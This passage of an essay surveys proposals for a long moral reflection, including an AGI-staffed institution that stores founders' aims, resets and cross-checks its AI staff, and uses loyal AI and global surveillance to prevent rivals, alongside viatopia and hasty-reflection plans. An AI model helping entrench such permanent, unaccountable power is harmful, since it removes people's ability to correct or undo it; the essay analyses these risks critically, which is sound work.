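Advanced AI might make an institution much harder to get rid of. Crooked Timber criticised the paper *AGI and Lock-in* for suggesting that an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years. In the paper, Finnveden and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Their argument has three steps.

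First, an institution would have to preserve its original purpose. A treaty does this poorly because its text doesn't settle questions that its drafters never considered. Founders could instead train an AI system until it could interpret their intentions correctly in thousands of difficult cases, and then store it. Computers can preserve such a system almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each copy of a piece of data has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Keeping copies on different continents would protect the system from any local disaster.

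Its staff would then have to keep pursuing those aims. Human officials have their own ambitions, and they retire and die. AI systems could do all their jobs, though learning on the job might gradually change the systems' goals. The institution could therefore reset them often and have other systems check their work. For a hard decision, it could start fresh copies of the original system, give each one the evidence in a different order, and check whether they reached the same conclusion. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

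Finally, the institution would have to defend itself. If it began with most of the world's economic and military power, it could build enough loyal AI systems to outnumber any opponents. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or leaving for space.

A worldwide institution staffed by AI would deal with most of the obstacles to a long restraint. States have fallen to invaders, quarrels over succession, new technology and revolts by their own soldiers. This institution would have no foreign enemies, and its staff would neither die nor mutiny. AI could also help rivals reach an agreement. Governments that distrust one another could jointly design a system to enforce a compromise, and each would know that the others couldn't break the agreement later.

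The evidence for this is theoretical. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that such an institution is feasible. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems' aims would stay fixed. They also assume that people can align AI with a chosen aim, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. They expect alignment to be easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race, because the institution could use slow and expensive methods and wouldn't need AI smarter than humans.

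The method would work whether or not the founders' aims were good. Examples of aims that an AI system could store include democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, and reverence for a particular religion. Error correction removes copying mistakes, but it would preserve the founders' own mistakes. Aristotle's contemporaries, for example, could have used this technology to preserve slavery.

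The techniques that prevent drift would also prevent people from learning. When an AI system changes its view after hearing a new argument, the institution has to decide whether the argument persuaded the system or corrupted it. To prevent drift, the institution could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments or stop philosophical progress everywhere, but either would defeat the purpose of a Long Reflection, which is to let arguments change what people want.

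Finnveden and colleagues suggest getting round this with an institution that resists every kind of change except a few that its founders approved of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This is probably the best design available, though the founders would still have to define a fair vote and an honest reflection in advance, with all the flaws that Dai lists. The founders could make the institution secure for a few decades and then extend that as they grew more confident, so its early stages would be reversible. The drawback is that there might never be a clear moment when anyone chose to make it permanent.

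The order of events is also a problem. Ord wants the reflection to come before superintelligence, but AI enforcers that could do any human job could also do AI research, so they could build what the ban prohibited. Governments would also have to hold off from racing until the enforcers were ready, the period when they most need help. Such an institution would be far more powerful than one that imposed only the bare minimum of constraints Ord hoped would be enough.

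### A shorter reflection

If nothing can make people or institutions sustain a long reflection, the alternative is a shorter one. Stocker thinks the best reply to his own essay is that a planet-sized computer might finish the reflection in days, before rivals had much chance to disrupt it. But while building the computer, people would again face the choices that the reflection was supposed to examine, and nothing about the project would stop them from racing.

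The builders would also have to decide how the machine should think. One of Dai's readers asks in what order it should learn things, since someone who reads history before philosophy may end up with different values from someone who does the reverse. The reader compares reflection to finding the prime factors of an enormous number. A person could spend a century following the best method they knew, find two small factors and wrongly conclude there were no more. Another reader objects that a number has the same factors whatever method people use, whereas moral answers may depend partly on the process that produces them.

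Anyone can check a proposed factorisation by multiplying the factors, but there is no equivalent check for an answer in ethics. If the machine's answer after three days was that humanity should fill the galaxy with some unfamiliar form of life, people would have to trust it or spend a long time thinking about the question themselves.

Stocker also doubts that moral philosophy is mostly computation. He thinks great works draw strength from the circumstances in which people wrote them, as Thucydides' history did from the war he lived through. And he wonders whether the machine's creators could judge it fairly. If they had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems while building it, they would have a strong motive to conclude that such systems don't matter.

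A more modest use of AI avoids some of these difficulties. If a program finds a gap in an argument, people can check the gap themselves, so they don't have to trust the program. Ord's narrow tools would work like this, and so would the arrangement MacAskill suggested early on, in which AI would supply arguments and people would keep the final judgement. But people would have to read and discuss the arguments, so this kind of reflection would take years at least.

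The forum proposal *An ecosystem of organizations to initiate a “Hasty Reflection”* recommends starting the reflection now, without waiting for existential security, and trying to finish before humanity spreads to other stars. A message to the nearest star and back takes more than eight years, so settlers could not take part in an ordinary conversation. The proposal includes better incentives for academics, prizes for researchers outside universities, alliances with political parties and the media, and research into faster-than-light communication, which would extend the deadline if physics allowed it.

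This plan doesn't require a worldwide halt or a world that has already been made safe. But its timetable looks doubtful, because the author thinks that the project may well take more than a millennium, while people might leave the solar system within a few centuries. Once the project reaches an answer, the plan is to "resiliently install the solution" throughout civilisation, so that settlers take it with them. If the solution turned out to be wrong, a hurried reflection would have caused the lock-in that the Long Reflection was supposed to prevent.

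### Viatopia

MacAskill proposes viatopia as a goal, without a deadline or a method for reaching it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares aiming for it to getting a good education, which helps a teenager who doesn't yet know what career they want. He contrasts this with utopianism, which means choosing the ideal society in advance and has a bad record. The other alternative he considers is solving the most urgent problems one by one, which gives people too little guidance when AI creates many huge problems at once.

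A viatopia would have things that are useful whatever people decide to aim for, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures open and encourage people to examine their values. People would come to accept the better arguments over time, and the whole arrangement would be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls this list provisional.

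Several items on MacAskill's list restate the old obstacles as goals, although viatopia need not involve a worldwide halt. A world that could reliably avoid war and destructive competition could probably also keep a moratorium, but MacAskill has not yet explained how to reach such a world. The list also includes both keeping options open and making the arrangement hard to overturn, and whether creating a viatopia would be irreversible depends on how he resolves the tension between them.

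Dai points out that MacAskill's essay presents viatopia as something for the period after superintelligence. The essay leaves open whether society should speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow down to gain wisdom and security. A viatopia that began after superintelligence would come too late to help with that choice.

### Reflecting while the economy grows

The critic who thinks stagnation would make people worse at reasoning would drop the halt and have people study ethics while their economies grew and settlers set out for other galaxies. People who reasoned badly would still lose out in trade and rivalry, and nobody would have to enforce a ban. A reader adds that people often become committed altruists because something in the world appals them. If a Long Reflection began only after the worst problems were under control, its members might grow up with weaker or different moral commitments.

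The history is more mixed than the critic suggests. The past 250 years of growth brought nuclear weapons and factory farming as well as faster moral change. Japan also made at least one important advance while it was closed to most of the world, though the critic knows of no great ones. In 1683 the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants, a basic tool of algebra, at about the same time as Leibniz did in Europe.

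Settling other galaxies also fails the test of reversibility. Finnveden and colleagues give it as an example of lock-in, because groups that left in different directions might never be able to coordinate again. MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. The critic's argument is much stronger for growth within the solar system, which could continue under the narrow reading of the Long Reflection for as long as the resources lasted.

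The changes that would bind people most firmly are also the hardest to undo:

| Change | Obstacle it would remove | Evidence that it works | Is it irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long Self-Correction | Rivalry for status, overconfidence, manipulation | Past moral progress, whose causes people dispute | No, if people rely on argument and education; perhaps, if they alter minds |
| Much longer lives | Indifference to the outcome, and haste to escape death | A laboratory game and some arithmetic | In practice, yes |
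| Preservation at death | Indifference to the outcome | None yet | No |
| Bodies for future generations | Short-sighted governments | Small effects in Wales and Finland; more in Israel, for five years | No, and parliaments can easily abolish them |
| Institutions run by AI | Defection, drift and disputed successions | Theoretical arguments | Yes, once they can defend themselves |
| Reflection done by AI | The length of the wait | None for ethics | Building the machine could be |
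| Hasty Reflection | The need for a halt and for safety first | None yet | Yes, once people install its answer |
| Viatopia | The need for everybody to stop | None for the whole; some parts are testable | Depends on how hard it is to overturn |
| Reflection alongside growth | Stagnation, and the need for a halt | Faster moral change in the past 250 years | Yes, if it includes settling other stars |
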